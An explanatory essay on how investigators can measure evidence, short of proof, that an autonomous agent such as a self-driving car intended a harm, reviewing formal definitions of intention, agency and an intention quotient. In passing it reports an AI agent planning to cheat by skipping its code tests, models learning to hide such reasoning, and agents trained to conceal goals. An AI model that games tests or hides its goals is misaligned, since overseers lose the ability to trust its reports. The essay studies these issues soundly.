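# Evidence, not proof, of intention when an agent acts in an uncertain environment

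## What an analyst is asked after an agent causes harm

An autonomous agent is a machine, usually software, that chooses actions without a person approving each one. Examples include self-driving cars and software assistants that shop online for their owners. When such an agent harms someone, investigators may have to decide whether it acted intentionally, often with only one record of the event. That record can make intention more or less plausible, but it cannot prove it when chance affects the outcome and nobody knows what the agent believed.

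In a hypothetical crash, a self-driving car approaches a crosswalk where a parked truck hides a pedestrian, who decides to cross. Rain has left a puddle, and the brakes and accelerator have less effect than usual on the wet stretch. The car hits the pedestrian. Investigators have the car's positions and speeds up to the moment of impact, and a court, a regulator or an insurer asks them whether the car meant to hit the pedestrian. *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues, 2023) uses a computer model of a crash like this to test a method for measuring evidence of intention, and *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) revises the method.

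Whether the agent intended the harm matters because people treat deliberate harm as worse than the same harm done by mistake. Judson, Elacqua and colleagues (2023), in *'Put the Car on the Stand'*, quote the US Supreme Court justice Oliver Wendell Holmes: "even a dog distinguishes between being stumbled over ..." They note that where the law penalizes an unintended harm, it will almost always penalize the intended version too, usually as heavily as it can. A car cannot pay a fine or go to prison, so the consequences fall on the people responsible for it. Cano Córdoba and colleagues think it plausible that manufacturers whose agents cause harm intentionally should be held to a higher standard than those whose agents cause it negligently or by pure accident.

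### Four grades of fault

The *Model Penal Code*, a template for criminal law that the American Law Institute completed in 1962 for US states to adopt, has careful definitions of the grades of fault. Adapted from the *Model Penal Code* and applied to a human driver in the same crash, they run as follows:

- Intention: causing the result is the person's "conscious object". The driver speeds up in order to hit the pedestrian.
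- Recklessness: the person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, in a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave. The driver knows that someone may well step out from behind the truck, and keeps up a dangerous speed anyway.
- Negligence: the person should be aware of such a risk and is not, in a gross departure from reasonable care. The driver never gives the truck a thought.
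- Accident: the harm happens without any of these faults. The driver slows down in good time and the car slides.

A reckless driver and a negligent one can look identical to a bystander, but only the reckless driver is aware of the risk. The Code also has a grade between intention and recklessness, called knowledge, for a person who is practically certain of causing the result but does not aim at it. Legal systems differ on whether to count knowledge as intention.

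Under the Code, showing that a person acted purposely also establishes knowledge, recklessness and negligence, but showing a lower grade does not establish a higher one. An analyst who cannot show that the car aimed at the pedestrian may still have enough evidence to show that it took an unreasonable risk.

Judson and colleagues consider whether a grade of fault that depends on a "conscious object" can apply to software, and answer that courts face much the same difficulty with people. A court can't replay a defendant's thoughts, so it looks at the facts and decides whether the person acted in a way consistent with purpose. An investigator can do the same for a program without first settling whether programs have minds. Cano Córdoba also sets aside the debate about machine consciousness, and uses "intention" to mean the state of the world that the agent plans towards. This is narrower than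 the word's meaning in law and philosophy, which also includes conditions about belief and desire, but an analyst can look for it in behaviour.

Whether the car intended the collision is also a separate question from whether its maker, owner or user was at fault. *Operational Agency* (2026), a legal paper, connects the two questions through the goal that engineers gave the system. If the reward function (the formula that scores the system's behaviour during training) favours getting around copyright protections, the paper counts that as direct evidence of a specific intent to infringe. A broad goal that foreseeably leads to harmful content, such as maximizing user engagement at all costs, might point only to recklessness or negligence.

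Whether a user was negligent depends on what they could foresee, and *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) points out that an agent may make hundreds of decisions after a single instruction. Someone who tells an agent to send an email can foresee that it will open the mail program, write the text and press send. They may not be able to foresee much else that it does, at least until the risks of such agents become common knowledge. A finding about the agent therefore does not settle who should be held liable. Judson and colleagues, for example, leave open what should follow when a software fault produces behaviour that looks intentional but the company's own documents show that it did not want that behaviour.

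### Policies, traces and the environment model

To study the car's behaviour precisely, an analyst needs to describe the choices it had. A *state* is one way the world can be at a given moment. Here it includes the positions of the car and the pedestrian, the car's speed, and how wet the road is. A *policy* is the rule that determines which action the agent takes in each state. The *observed trace* is the recorded sequence of states that led to the collision.

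The *environment model* covers everything the agent does not choose. Cano Córdoba and colleagues use a Markov decision process for it, which lists the states, the actions available in each, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. These probabilities do not depend on earlier history, so the state has to include anything from the past that still matters.

A very small version of the crash needs only three states: *approaching*, *collision* and *clear*. The car makes one choice, in the *approaching* state, and then the event is over. Suppose that on the wet road the probabilities are these:

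| Action while approaching | Probability of collision | Probability of clear |
|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Coast | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Accelerate | 0.6 | 0.4 |

A policy for this model picks one row. The car hits the pedestrian three times in ten if its policy is to brake and six times in ten if its policy is to accelerate. The event under investigation is a set of states, called the *outcome set*, which here contains only *collision*. The observed trace is *approaching, collision*.

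This trace lists states but not actions, so it does not show which row the car picked. A fuller record that included speed would help, since a drop in speed suggests braking, but it might not identify the action on a slippery road. In the model that Cano Córdoba and colleagues use, accelerating on a dry road adds 1 or 2 metres per second, braking takes off 1 or 2, and coasting keeps the speed or takes off 1. On the slippery stretch, braking and accelerating may each leave the speed unchanged, so a constant speed through the puddle is compatible with all three actions.

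Their full model covers a stretch of road 60 metres long and has about 120,000 states and 400,000 transitions. The pedestrian is part of the environment and moves at most a metre at a time, with probabilities that favour using the crosswalk and avoiding the car. The whole analysis depends on these probabilities being right. The researchers acknowledge that for many real incidents, nobody has a model that captures everything relevant.

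### Why investigators cannot read the goal in a learned policy

An analyst can easily determine the intentions of some older programs. Researchers in symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and statements, built belief-desire-intention agents, drawing on the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of intention as a part of planning. Such a program stores its beliefs, the outcomes it desires, and the goal it has committed to, and it derives its actions from these entries. Cano Córdoba and colleagues write that "one just needs to read off the intentions" from the code. If the car in the crash ran on a program like this, an investigator could look up whether its goal at the time was, for example, "reach the end of the street" or "hit the pedestrian".

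Most modern agents have no line of code that specifies what they are aiming for. In reinforcement learning, a common way of training them, the agent tries actions, receives rewards, and gradually adjusts its policy to get more reward. The result may be a neural network, a large collection of numbers that turns a description of the scene into "brake", "coast" or "accelerate". The agent may well still plan towards something in effect.

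The reward function that the engineers wrote is worth reading for evidence of the agent's goal, but it shows what they rewarded, and the trained policy may be different. Cano Córdoba writes that a policy can fall short of the goal behind it because training stopped too early, the agent had to trade several goals against one another, or the training environment differed from the real one. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) note in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that some training methods can also inadvertently reinforce goals that nobody chose, such as acquiring resources or power.

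Many agents built on language models also leave a record of their reasoning, called a chain of thought, which they write before they act. This record can be very revealing. Ezell and colleagues cite an evaluation in which one of OpenAI's agents wrote out a plan to cheat by skipping the tests of its own code. The same research found that penalizing a model for reasoning about cheating can teach it to hide the bad behaviour. An investigator should probably treat a chain of thought more like a suspect's statement than like the goal entry in a belief-desire-intention program.

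### Holding the trace alone, or the trace and the agent

What the analyst can conclude depends heavily on what the investigators have. Some have only the trace, perhaps because the manufacturer refused access to the software or has updated it since the crash. Others also have the agent and can run it in situations that never occurred. With a human driver, only the first case is possible, because investigators can question a driver but not rerun one.

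Judson and colleagues show what access to the agent can add. In their example, a self-driving car enters an intersection without the right of way while another car has its right-turn signal on. The other car goes straight ahead and the two collide. The log fits a reasonable car that trusted the signal, as human drivers commonly do. It also fits an impatient car that was indifferent to the risk, and what Judson and colleagues call a pathological car, which looks for opportunities to crash without blatantly breaking traffic law, perhaps as part of an insurance fraud.

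From the log alone, an investigator cannot tell whether the car was reasonable, impatient or pathological. With the program, the investigator can check whether a different turn signal could have kept the car waiting, which is true only of the reasonable car. The investigator can then check what the car would have done if it had arrived before the other car, with no turn signal showing. The reasonable and impatient cars would have gone, while the pathological car would have waited to bait the other driver into crossing in front of it.

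The same difference affects the measurements that Cano Córdoba and colleagues propose. They use "agency" to mean how much any driver could have changed the chance of a collision, which an analyst can calculate from the trace and a good environment model. In the three-state model, that chance lies between 0.3 and 0.6 whatever the driver does. Their intention quotient measures where this particular car falls within that range, so the analyst also needs the car's own policy to calculate it.

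Access to the agent is not always enough. If the policy is a neural network, Cano Córdoba and colleagues would first have to translate it into the terms of the environment model, at least for the states that matter. If the agent chooses partly at random, with probabilities that the analyst does not know, the analyst has to sample its decisions many times because a single rerun means little. An analyst without the agent could try to reconstruct its policy from recordings through inverse reinforcement learning, which searches for the reward function that best explains observed behaviour. However, this requires a set of traces, and one crash supplies only one. Cano Córdoba also warns that the technique could be vulnerable to agents trained to hide their goals.

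Which position an analyst is in often depends on what companies keep and agree to share. According to Ezell and colleagues, public databases of AI incidents rely on voluntary reports and usually leave out sensitive material such as chains of thought. They want developers and deployers to keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the agent's tools, and to give investigators access on request. For a crash like the one at the crosswalk, the most useful thing to keep would be a working copy of the exact software that was driving.

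### Proof and evidence

To prove that the car intended the collision, an analyst would have to exclude every rival explanation: that it was reckless, that it was badly designed, that its sensors misled it, that it was unlucky. Evidence requires much less. A fact is evidence of intention if it makes some of the rivals less probable compared with intention, even if it excludes none of them. (Courts use "proof" more loosely. A criminal court that requires proof beyond reasonable doubt is setting a standard for how strong the evidence must be.)

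The three-state model shows the difference between evidence and proof. A collision is twice as probable if the car accelerated (0.6) as if it braked (0.3), so a collision is some evidence that the car accelerated. It isn't proof, because a braking car can also collide. If the road is dry and braking always stops the car in time, a collision proves that the car didn't brake. But the car could have either accelerated or coasted, and neither action would establish what it intended.

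An analyst with access to the agent can produce stronger proofs of the same limited kind. Judson and colleagues' tool translates a program into logic and can prove how it would decide across a family of situations, for instance with the other car anywhere between two points on the road. The result is mathematically certain within those limits, and they remark that the car, unlike a human witness, cannot lie. The proof can show that the program would have gone whatever the signal, but the conclusion that the car was reckless is still the investigator's interpretation.

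In 2023, Cano Córdoba and colleagues claimed only "incomplete evidence of intentional behavior" because they did not model the agent's beliefs and their environment contained chance. In the thesis, Cano Córdoba explains that an agent that intended the outcome would behave as the analyst observed, but an agent acting at random might happen to behave that way too.

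## Why one trace cannot prove intention

An analyst who has only the record of the crash cannot prove intention, for four reasons. The car may have matched a harmful plan by chance. It may have had so little influence over the outcome that its choices are weak evidence of what it intended. The record does not contain the car's beliefs or its goal, and different combinations of the two produce the same driving. Finally, the analyst's model of the environment may be wrong. More data can reduce the problems of chance, low influence and a poor model, although each needs a different sort of data. But no amount of recorded behaviour can establish the car's beliefs and goal unless the analyst also assumes something about how the car makes decisions.

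### Chance

Suppose the car made four decisions on its way to the crosswalk, choosing each time to brake, coast or accelerate, and that a plan to hit the pedestrian requires one particular action each time. A car that chooses at random, with equal odds, matches the whole plan 1 time in 81 (1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3). If only two of the four decisions affected the outcome, a random car matches the part of the plan that matters 1 time in 9.

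The log may contain fewer informative decisions than it appears to, because the car's speed on the slippery stretch may not show which action it took. The 1 in 81 figure is the chance that a random car matches the plan, not the chance that a car that matched the plan was random. If a thousand random cars drove down the street, about 12 would match all four decisions, and investigators mostly look at cars that have hit someone.

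Chance in the environment also affects the outcome. In the three-state model, a car that brakes can still hit the pedestrian, and one that accelerates to hit them misses four times in ten. Neither a collision nor a near miss therefore proves what the car was trying to do.

An analyst with access to the agent can quickly shrink this gap by putting the car back in the same four situations and watching it choose again. A random car would match the plan on three runs in a row only once in 531,441 times. The probability never reaches zero, but it soon becomes too small to matter. An analyst with only the trace can't observe any decisions beyond the four it contains.

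Random driving is an easy explanation to rule out, though, since nobody designs a car to drive at random. Repetition shows that the behaviour is systematic but doesn't show its purpose. A car designed to arrive quickly might accelerate at all four decisions on every run, whether or not a pedestrian was there.

### Little influence over the outcome

Now suppose the road is flooded, and the probability of a collision is 0.58 if the car brakes, 0.59 if it coasts and 0.60 if it accelerates. Accelerating is the most harmful choice, but it raises the probability of a collision by only two percentage points compared with braking. Whether the car is trying to hit the pedestrian or protect them, it has hardly any reason to prefer one action over another, so something as minor as a preference for a smooth ride could determine what it does.

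Low agency weakened the evidence in the crash that Cano Córdoba and colleagues modelled. Along the observed trace, the probability of a collision differed by an average of only 0.18 between the best and worst comparison policies. According to a footnote in Cano Córdoba's thesis, the researchers had programmed the car to reach the end of the street and to hit the pedestrian if the opportunity arose, but by their own standard the trace was too weak to show this.

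In the extreme case, the agent has no influence on the outcome. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) describes a mouse in a grid with a black hole in it. The mouse ends up in the hole whichever way it moves, so a mouse that wanders aimlessly looks the same as one that is trying to reach the hole. Similarly, if a collision was certain from the moment the pedestrian stepped out, the car's later actions are uninformative about its intention.

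Better sensor data from the same last seconds would not help, because the car had no more influence than the existing data shows. An earlier part of the record might help, because the car may have had a real choice ten seconds before it reached the water. Otherwise, the analyst has to see how the car behaves in situations where its choices matter more, which requires access to the agent as well as the trace.

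### Hidden beliefs and goals

Suppose those two gaps are gone. The car certainly accelerated, it always accelerates in this situation, and accelerating doubled the probability of a collision compared with braking. At least four combinations of goal and belief would still explain what it did:

| The car's goal | The car's belief | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Hit the pedestrian | Someone is behind the truck, and speed makes a collision more likely | Intention |
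| Arrive early | Someone may well be behind the truck | Recklessness |
| Arrive early | Nobody is behind the truck | Negligence or accident |
| Avoid a collision | Someone is behind the truck, and the car can get past before they step out | Negligence or accident |

The last row is the most awkward. Suppose the car believes the probability of a collision is 0.3 if it brakes and 0.1 if it accelerates. It accelerates to protect the pedestrian, but the true probability of hitting them if it does so is 0.6. The thesis gives an example with the same problem, a car that misreads speed-limit signs. In both cases the car has an innocent goal and a false belief, but an observer sees only how it drives.

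Running the car again in the same situation does not separate these rows, because all four cars accelerate every time.

### Knowing the whole policy

One might hope that the ambiguity would disappear if the analyst knew the car's entire policy and the car knew everything relevant about the world. Cano Córdoba and colleagues start from this ideal case. In their 2023 paper, if an agent with perfect knowledge intends an outcome, then its policy reaches that outcome with the highest probability that any comparison policy could achieve, whatever state it starts from. In symbols, where *I* is the intended outcome, π is the agent's policy and *s* is any state:

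P(reach *I* from *s*, following π) = the maximum of P(reach *I* from *s*) over the comparison policies

In the 2025 thesis, Cano Córdoba states the condition as "if and only if". This adds the converse, that the agent intends any outcome whose probability its policy maximizes. A very simple robot is enough to show that the converse is false.

The robot delivers parcels to a loading dock. It can turn left, along a short corridor with a puddle in the middle, or right, along a longer dry one. Both lead to the dock, and it cannot turn back in either. Its engineers rewarded it for arriving quickly, so it always turns left. At the start, its probability of crossing the puddle is therefore 1, the highest possible. The probability is also 1 once it is in the puddle. From the dry corridor or the dock, no policy can reach the puddle, so the robot's probability of 0 is the maximum there too. The robot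 satisfies the condition in every state, so under the thesis's wording it intends to cross the puddle. But it would still turn left if someone mopped the floor, because the left corridor is shorter.

Every policy in this model eventually reaches the dock, so the robot has no agency over reaching it, but it has the maximum agency, 1, over crossing the puddle. An analyst who tested both outcomes would find strong evidence that the robot intended to cross the puddle and none that it intended to reach the dock. If the delivery had a time limit, the analyst would find evidence that the robot intended to reach the dock, but only because the short corridor would then be the only way to succeed. The evidence that it intended to cross the puddle would be just as strong.

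Nothing in this example is uncertain. The floor plan is correct, the policy is known, and the robot has no false beliefs. The analyst still can't tell the goal from a side effect of pursuing it, because the policy maximizes both. The same problem arises with a car that accelerates towards the crosswalk to get home early.

The example does not refute the 2023 version, which gives only a necessary condition for intention. In the ideal case, an analyst can use it to reject a proposed intention, because an agent that could have made the outcome more likely, and did not, was not single-mindedly pursuing it. But an analyst cannot infer the intention just because the agent made the outcome as likely as it could. The thesis's measurements do not depend on the stronger wording, since the definition that follows it refers only to an agent that "shows evidence of intentional behaviour".

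### Splitting behaviour into goals and competence

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) prove a more general result in *Occam's Razor is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*. They treat a policy as the product of a reward function, which represents what the agent wants, and a planner, which is whatever process turns that reward into actions. An analyst who sees the policy cannot recover both parts without further assumptions, because many pairs of reward function and planner yield exactly the same policy.

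Applied to a car that always speeds up near pedestrians, three of these pairs are:

- a perfectly competent planner, with a reward for hitting pedestrians;
- a perfectly incompetent planner, which always does the worst thing for its reward, with a reward for keeping pedestrians safe;
- a planner that ignores its reward and always accelerates, with any reward at all.

These pairs agree in every state, so even a complete list of what the car would do in every possible situation could not distinguish them. Armstrong and Mindermann show that an analyst cannot rule out absurd pairs, such as the second and third, by choosing the simplest explanation. Some of the absurd pairs are about as simple as any pair that fits the behaviour can be, while a realistic account, with complicated wants and a planner that makes particular kinds of mistake, may well be more complex.

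The result holds only if the analyst knows nothing about the planner except what the behaviour shows. Analysts of software often know more. The manufacturer can say how it trained the policy and on which reward, and the car's record on ordinary trips shows that it is good at reaching destinations. An analyst who therefore assumes that the car is reasonably competent can reject the perfectly incompetent planner. That assumption is sensible, but it comes from outside the trace, and a finding of intention depends on it.

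In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) make the stronger assumption that an internal model of the world guides the agent's actions. From this they derive bounds on how the agent could act in an environment where nobody has observed it, which set a theoretical limit on what anyone can predict from behavioural data alone. Within these bounds, two agents with identical records may have different beliefs and may act differently when the situation changes. An analyst who wants to know what the car would have done with the pedestrian in plain view may therefore get a range of possible answers from its past driving.

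### What definitions of intention require

Definitions of intention that include the agent's beliefs can separate a goal from a side effect, but they need inputs that a trace does not contain. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) uses the probabilities the agent assigns to the different ways the world might work, its utilities (numbers for how good each result would be for it), and a reference set of other actions it could have taken.

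Roughly, an agent intends to affect something if the effect is what makes its action worth choosing. To test this, the analyst assumes the effect would happen anyway and asks whether some action in the reference set would then be at least as good as the one chosen. The agent intends a particular result only if that result is also the best of those it thinks possible. A surgeon who operates on a dying patient intends to affect whether the patient lives, but does not intend the death if the patient dies.

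Their example of a bomb shows how much a judgment about intention depends on the agent's utilities. Louis plants a bomb at the table where his cousin Rufus is having lunch with Sibella, and it kills them both. In one version, Rufus's death is worth 100 units to Louis and Sibella's is worth nothing. In another, each death is worth 50. Going to jail is worth −200 to him in both. If he puts the chance of jail at one in ten, the expected loss is 20, so planting the bomb is worth 80 to him in either version.

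In the version where only Rufus matters, Louis would not plant the bomb if Rufus were going to die anyway, but he would still plant it if only Sibella were going to die anyway, so he intends Rufus's death and not hers. In the version where both matter, he would plant the bomb even if one of them were certain to die, since the other death is worth 50 to him and the risk of jail subtracts only 20. He would leave it at home only if both were certain to die. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore look for the smallest set of effects that would remove his reason to act if they were certain to happen anyway, which here contains both deaths. A film of the restaurant would be the same in both versions, so it could not show whether he intended Sibella's death.

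The same action by the same agent can also support different conclusions about intention, depending on which alternatives the analyst includes in the reference set. In another of their examples, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. If the alternative is not working at all, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her. If the alternative is a different job at the same pay that would please his parents, he intends only to impress her, because he would have had the money anyway.

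*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) builds on this work and states the central idea more simply. An agent intended to cause an outcome with its action if another action would have been just as good, had that other action also been guaranteed to cause the outcome. For example, suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob intended to get the money, because he would not have lit the fire if he could have had the money without it. He did not intend to destroy the car, because he would have lit the fire even if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

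This handles the delivery robot correctly. If the long corridor also had a puddle, the robot would still prefer the short one, so crossing the puddle is a side effect. The same test would also distinguish the cars at the crosswalk. Suppose a collision were certain even if the car braked. A car that accelerated only to hit the pedestrian would no longer have a reason to accelerate, and a small saving in fuel would be enough to make it brake or coast. A car that accelerated to get home early would still accelerate.

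Whether an agent intended an outcome depends on the agent's own beliefs. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, and also Ward and colleagues, discuss an old philosophical example in which Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, loses control of the car because he is nervous, and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he did not intend to kill him by running over that pedestrian. A recording of the street, even with proof of the murder plan, would wrongly suggest that he did.

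The observed trace records, at most, what the car did and what happened next. It does not include the car's probabilities or utilities, and the analyst has to choose the reference set. The trace also does not show what the car would have done if the collision had been certain, because that situation never arose.

Ward and colleagues avoid some of these problems with a behavioural definition that replaces the agent's utilities with a test of whether the agent changes its policy when the outcome is guaranteed. They prove that this definition gives the same answers as their belief-based one under two assumptions. The agent must be robustly optimal, meaning that it chooses the best policy for its goal under every possible change to the environment, and it must switch policies only when the new one is strictly better. In practice, the observer must also share the agent's causal picture of the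 situation and be able to make enough changes to test it.

Two agents trained to play CoinRun illustrate the test. In this video game, the player runs through a level to collect a coin. Researchers trained the first agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right, and the second on levels where the coin's position varied. On an ordinary level both agents run to the right and get the coin, so a single trace would not be enough to distinguish them. When the researchers placed the coin directly in front of the first agent, it ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The second agent collected coins wherever they were. By the behavioural definition, only the second agent intended to get the coin.

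An experiment with GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, shows that such tests can still leave beliefs uncertain. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When they repeated the request and added that the user already knew how to make C-4, it refused. If GPT-4 had been indifferent to teaching the user about explosives, the added information should not have changed its response. Taken at face value, the test therefore implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make C-4. The researchers suggest two other explanations for the refusal. GPT-4 may not have connected the French text with C-4 until the user named it, much as Louis did not recognize his uncle, in which case the teaching was unintended. Or naming the explosive may have changed the balance between being helpful and being harmless, in which case the teaching may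 have been intended after all.

More data can therefore reduce uncertainty about an agent's beliefs and goals if it shows how the agent responds to well-chosen changes. Ward and colleagues cite Richens and Everitt's result that a robustly optimal agent's behaviour is enough to reconstruct the correct causal model of its environment. This reconstruction requires the agent's responses to many changes and an assumption about its competence, and a single trace provides neither.

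### An environment model that may be wrong

All the probabilities so far come from a model that somebody built. Suppose a fast car usually gets past the crosswalk before the pedestrian reaches its lane, and the true collision probabilities are 0.5 for braking, 0.4 for coasting and 0.3 for accelerating. The analyst, however, uses the three-state model, in which accelerating has the highest collision probability. If the car accelerates and hits the pedestrian, the analyst will think it chose the most dangerous action, when it actually chose the safest one and was unlucky.

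An analyst cannot find the mistake from the crash itself, because both sets of figures allow for a collision after accelerating, and a single event is almost useless for checking a probability. The analyst needs data about the street rather than the car, such as braking tests on wet asphalt or counts of what pedestrians do when a truck blocks their view. Cano Córdoba hopes that realistic simulators and "digital twins", detailed computer copies of physical systems, will make good models easier to obtain. More data can close much of this gap, although some of the conditions on the day of the crash may be impossible to recover.

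A model can also be wrong because it leaves something out or describes it too coarsely. The model in the thesis measures position in whole metres and speed in whole metres per second, up to 5. A real car makes its decisions in a continuous world, and Cano Córdoba accepts that such an abstraction may lose fine detail. If the car swerved half a metre to avoid the pedestrian, a model like this might not represent the swerve.

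The event must also be defined carefully. The formula for a collision printed in both the 2023 paper and the thesis covers every state in which the car and the pedestrian are within 5 metres of each other along the road *or* across it. A car 40 metres away from a pedestrian who is standing in line with it would therefore count as having hit them. The "or" is presumably a slip for "and", but an analyst who used the formula as printed would measure the probability of the wrong event.

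The verdict can also depend on how finely the analyst divides up events. In one version of the trolley problem, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner consider a person who diverts a runaway trolley onto a loop of track, where hitting one man will stop it before it reaches five others. The person intends the hit but not the death if the model has separate variables for "the trolley hits the man" and "the man dies", but intends the death if a single variable covers both. The verdict could change in the same way if a model of the crosswalk treated contact with the pedestrian and injury to the pedestrian as one event.

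Researchers also disagree about how to model the other people in the scene. Cano Córdoba and colleagues defend putting the pedestrian in the environment model because, from the car's point of view, it makes no difference whether another person's behaviour comes from careful reasoning or from chance, as long as the probabilities are accurate. Rajcic and Søgaard object to single-agent models because real agents respond to one another. In their example, two mice compete for one piece of cheese, and each has to guess whether the other is bluffing. Calculating the best strategies quickly becomes impractical as the number of possible decisions grows. Fixed probabilities are probably good enough for a pedestrian who never saw the car, but they would be much less convincing if the driver and the pedestrian were each waiting for the other to go.

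### Whether goals are in the eye of the beholder

Rajcic and Søgaard raise a more fundamental objection than any of the four gaps. They argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because any measurement shows only how well a formal model fits a system. On their view, several accounts of the car's goal may be equally good, each useful in its own context, and the analyst is not missing a fact about what the car was aiming for.

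They mainly criticize a measure by MacDermott and colleagues, in which a system is directed towards a goal to the extent that an observer can predict its behaviour by assuming it optimizes for that goal. Some of the problems they raise are technical and, they say, would be easy to fix. In a maze without cheese, for instance, every route is equally good for finding cheese, so a wandering mouse counts as an optimal cheese-seeker.

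Their objection about granularity is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may be after that piece, any cheese, food in general, or something to eat right now. Each description adds or removes a condition, and there is no general way to tell which conditions belong to the goal. Likewise, a single crash in which a car hits a pedestrian is consistent with the car aiming at that pedestrian, at any pedestrian, or at anything in the road.

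Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that looking inside a system can reveal its goals. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two artificial tasks, and then trained classifiers to identify a network's task from its raw weights. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is weak support for a claim about agents in general because the networks were tiny, the tasks were synthetic, and raw weights are hard to interpret. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the choice of classifier could explain the result, but they favour the explanation that networks do not encode goals directly.

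Someone who defends graded evidence of intention can accept much of this. A court or an insurer asks about a particular event, the collision, which the analyst can specify before measuring anything. It does not ask for the one true description of the car's goal. For many purposes it does not matter whether the car was aiming at this pedestrian or at pedestrians in general, since either would be intentional harm. A claim about the car's goal also leads to predictions about what the car will do in new situations, which can turn out to be wrong.

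Rajcic and Søgaard are "amenable" to the view that such measures are useful tools even if goals are elusive in theory, provided that researchers state their modelling assumptions prominently and apply the methods only in suitable settings. A researcher could then report that, given this model of the street and these comparison policies, the car behaved much as a car aiming at the pedestrian would.

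A judgement of intention depends on the model used to make it. A defender might reply that a car's speed also depends on the frame of reference, and that this doesn't make speed subjective. But physicists have an exact rule for converting a speed from one frame to another, and there is no such rule for converting a judgement of intention from one model to another. If two analysts choose different comparison policies and get different answers, they have to argue about which policies are reasonable for a car on a wet street, and they can't settle that from the trace.

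## Measuring the evidence in the observed trace

An analyst who has the observed trace, the car's policy and a model of the street can measure how strongly the driving suggests an intention to hit the pedestrian. On a conference poster, Cano Córdoba and colleagues summarize their method as two conditions: the car behaved almost as if it were maximizing the probability of a collision (measured by the intention quotient), and it could have behaved otherwise (measured by agency).

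### Choices to make before calculating

Both numbers depend on the outcome set, the environment model, the comparison policies and the thresholds. An analyst should settle these before seeing any results, because someone who knows the results can adjust the choices to get the answer they want.

The analyst first defines the outcome set, because every later probability is the probability of reaching that set from a given state, with no time limit. Cano Córdoba writes the set as a logical formula over labels such as *collision* and *goal*, combined with "and", "or" and "not". The set might contain all collisions or only those above a certain speed, and the same driving can score differently on each.

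The printed collision formula joins its two 5-metre limits with "or", where "and" was presumably meant. The car moves at most 5 metres per step, so it can't jump over the 10-metre stretch around the pedestrian. With "or", every car that drove past would therefore count as having hit the pedestrian, even if the pedestrian never left the pavement. With "and", the formula describes a square around the car, which makes much more sense, although it still includes near misses because it reaches 5 metres to each side. The published results depend on the condition in the program, so readers who want to rely on them can check it in the code that Cano Córdoba and colleagues released with the paper.

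Next, the environment model supplies the probabilities. For the crash, the researchers made the road slippery from 20 to 45 metres along the street, with a slipperiness factor of 2.5, where 1 means a dry road. They also gave the pedestrian a "hesitancy factor" of 0.5. Despite the name, a higher factor means less hesitation. A pedestrian with a factor of 0 never steps within reach of a car, and one with a factor of 1 ignores cars. None of these numbers would appear in a real car's log, so an investigator would have to estimate them.

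If the comparison policies include a car that parks at the start of the street, almost any car that moves will look dangerous next to it. Cano Córdoba and colleagues therefore leave out policies that stop the car when no pedestrian is within 15 metres. They set no such limit on dangerous policies, so the highest collision probability comes from a car that does everything it can to hit the pedestrian. The comparison set must also include the car under investigation, because otherwise its quotient can fall below 0 or rise above 1.

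Finally, the analyst needs to set a minimum level of agency and lower and upper limits for the intention quotient. The pedestrian study uses 0.5 for agency, and 0.25 and 0.75 for the quotient. Cano Córdoba calls these values "reasonable arbitrary choices" and writes that in a real case the thresholds should suit the problem and the standard of evidence, and ideally all stakeholders should agree on them beforehand.

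### Agency and the quotient at one state

At any state, the analyst needs three probabilities of reaching the outcome set: the lowest that any comparison policy could achieve (the minimum), the one that the agent's own policy gives (the agent's probability), and the highest that any comparison policy could achieve (the maximum). The two measures are then:

agency = maximum − minimum

intention quotient = (agent − minimum) ÷ (maximum − minimum)

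In the three-state model, the minimum is 0.3 (braking) and the maximum is 0.6 (accelerating), so agency is 0.3. A car that brakes has a quotient of 0, one that accelerates has 1, and one that coasts has 0.2 ÷ 0.3, or 0.67. A car that accelerates on the flooded road also has a quotient of 1, even though its choice hardly mattered. The difference shows only in the agency, which is 0.02 there because the probabilities run from 0.58 to 0.60.

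The full street has about 120,000 states, so a computer has to find the three probabilities. Cano Córdoba and colleagues use probabilistic model checking, which calculates exactly how likely a system is to reach a given set of states. One way to do this is to work backwards from the collision states, which each get the value 1. The value of an earlier state is the average of the values of the states that could follow it, weighted by how likely each is. Choosing the most dangerous action in every state gives the maximum probability, choosing the safest gives the minimum, and following the car's policy gives the agent's probability. Each calculation usually took less than a second.

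The agent's probability therefore depends on everything the car would do from that state onwards, including on branches that never happened. Suppose the three-state model has one more state at the beginning, *far away*, from which the car reaches *approaching* whatever it does. At *far away*, the minimum collision probability is 0.3 and the maximum is 0.6. A car that will later accelerate already has a probability of 0.6 there, and so a quotient of 1, though it has not yet done anything dangerous. Its single decision to accelerate produces a high quotient at both states, so an analyst should not treat successive states with high quotients as independent evidence.

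### Agency and the quotient along a trace

The agency of a trace is the average of the agency at its states. The quotient of a trace is a weighted average of the quotients at its states, and the weight of each state is its agency. States where the car could change little therefore count for little:

trace quotient = sum of (agency × quotient) ÷ sum of agency

There is a simpler way to write this. At each state, agency multiplied by the quotient is just the agent's probability minus the minimum, because the denominator of the quotient is the agency. So:

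trace quotient = sum of (agent − minimum) ÷ sum of (maximum − minimum)

This version also works at states with zero agency, where the quotient would be 0 ÷ 0, because these states add zero to both sums.

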